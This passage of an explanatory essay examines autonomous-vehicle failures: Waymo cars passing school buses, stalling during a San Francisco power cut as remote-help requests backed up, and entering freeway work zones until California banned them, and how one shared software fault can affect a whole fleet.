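A person is a weak backup for a camera in low sun, because glare that saturates the camera also dazzles the driver, and both can miss the same pedestrian. Even an attentive driver may be little help then, and the safest response is to slow down before anyone appears. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the view of the road was clear, and an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian the software misclassified.

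### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. Waymo said the car had been pulling out of a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case", meaning a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle.

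Stopped school buses are rare per mile driven, but a large fleet will meet them constantly because buses stop on the same streets at the same times every school day. If the lane beside the bus is clear, a car that only avoids obstacles will not stop. To stop correctly, the software has to recognise the bus and infer from its shape and position that children may be crossing, even when the lights aren't visible.

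Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several such incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall of this kind is a software update filed with the federal regulator, and the cars do not go back to a dealer. Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had continued to pass its buses in November, after the company said it had updated the software. Even one violation after the update shows that it did not solve the problem. The update may still have helped, but nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars passed legally before and after it.

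### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. The cars seem to have interpreted the scene fairly well. Waymo later said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

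Such a queue can grow quickly. If each answer takes 30 seconds, to use an invented figure, Waymo's 70 or so remote workers can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars are in the darkened area and a fifth of them ask for help every minute, 200 requests come in and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a person.

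Requesting help is a cautious choice for a single car at a broken signal. It worked badly here because the power cut made hundreds of cars request help at the same moment. A test with a single car would not have revealed the problem, however many dark signals it crossed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The change reduces the number of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may be confused.

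### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Baron, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told reporters that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another Waymo engineer said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that roadworks and police activity can look different on freeways than on city streets.

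In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. One couple told CBS News that their taxi sped up as it drove through a construction zone with signs, lights and police ahead. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall covering 3,871 vehicles, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

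Waymo brought freeway rides back in late July. In August, the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC (2026), approved a filing by the company on its passenger service, and Waymo expanded its Californian service area. The problem then returned:

- On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.
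- On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day.

The DMV did not announce the ban until 17 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said Waymo's freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV stressed that the cars had entered work zones again despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the incidents on Route 101, but gave no date for resuming freeway rides. It is still testing on freeways with safety drivers,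 and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that it may do so outside California.

The ban was much narrower than Cruise's suspension, since Waymo's taxis could keep operating on city streets. In April, California had adopted new rules that tightened its oversight of self-driving cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

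None of these accounts describes what the sensors registered. The cars may have failed to detect the cones and signs, or they may have detected them and still treated the lane as open. The second explanation is plausible because a closed lane can look drivable. Under American guidelines, the cones that close off a lane on a 65-mile-an-hour road can be up to 65 feet apart, which leaves plenty of room for a car to pass between them. The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 is similarly difficult because the road ahead of the patrol cars is empty and drivers stay behind them only by convention.

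Waymo's engineers presumably know whether the cars miss the cones or detect them but misread what the pattern means. Better detection would help only with the first problem. Live data on closures could prevent both kinds of error, but only if road crews report every closure promptly and accurately.

The November incidents prove that the summer's fix was incomplete, though it may still have reduced incursions. Waymo reported more than a dozen incursions in roughly six months of public freeway service. At that rate, it would have had at least six or seven more between late July and early November. The DMV named one closure in that period, which three cars entered. The difference could mean that the fix helped, that the cars' routes had fewer closures, or that some incursions never became public. None of the published accounts gives the number of closures the cars encountered and handled correctly,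 which an outsider would need to tell these explanations apart.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the danger, because they don't count incursions without collisions. News reports of incidents can mislead in the other direction, by making the cars seem to be getting worse when they are not. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

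### One fix and one fault for the whole fleet

Supporters of self-driving cars often argue that one software update can correct a mistake in every car at once. The recalls partly support this, because Waymo could update thousands of cars without sending them to a garage.

Sending the update is quick, but the rest of the process can take months. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for about two months before it was ready to return, and three of them were in a closed work zone again a little over three months later. Uber needed nine months before it would test on public roads again, and then only at low speed. Releasing an update in stages delays the fix further for most of the fleet. In a more successful case, federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and odd behaviour, and Baron reports that it ended after the company updated its software.

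The same arrangement spreads faults. At the time of the Tempe crash, all of Uber's other Volvo XC90 test cars used the same system, according to the NTSB. Any of them could have lost a pedestrian's path in the same way, in any of the five places where Uber was testing. The three cars near Burlingame may also have shared a fault. If each car had a 1 per cent chance of entering the closure, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a million. The same software, map or missing closure notice is a far more likely cause.

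A shared fault causes a failure only in cars that encounter the condition that triggers it. A car that never uses freeways can have a fault in recognising freeway closures for years without harm.

A shared fault mainly changes how failures cluster. Suppose that each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 per cent chance of freezing at a dark traffic light. In a power cut, about ten would stop, and the rest would drive round them. Now suppose that 1,000 driverless cars run one software version, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes every car freeze. The average is still ten stopped cars per power cut, but most versions would stop none, while a faulty one would stop all 1,000 at once, perhaps blocking fire engines.

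An average crash rate does not show this difference, and neither does a long trouble-free record if no power cut occurred during it. To find such faults in advance, a company has to test many cars together in situations that affect all of them, and the tests have to include the demands the cars place on its remote staff.

When a company learns of a fault that its cars share, it can keep them out of the conditions that trigger it much faster than it can repair the software. Waymo's freeway suspension of 11 November took effect in five metropolitan areas on a single day, before the company had a new fix.
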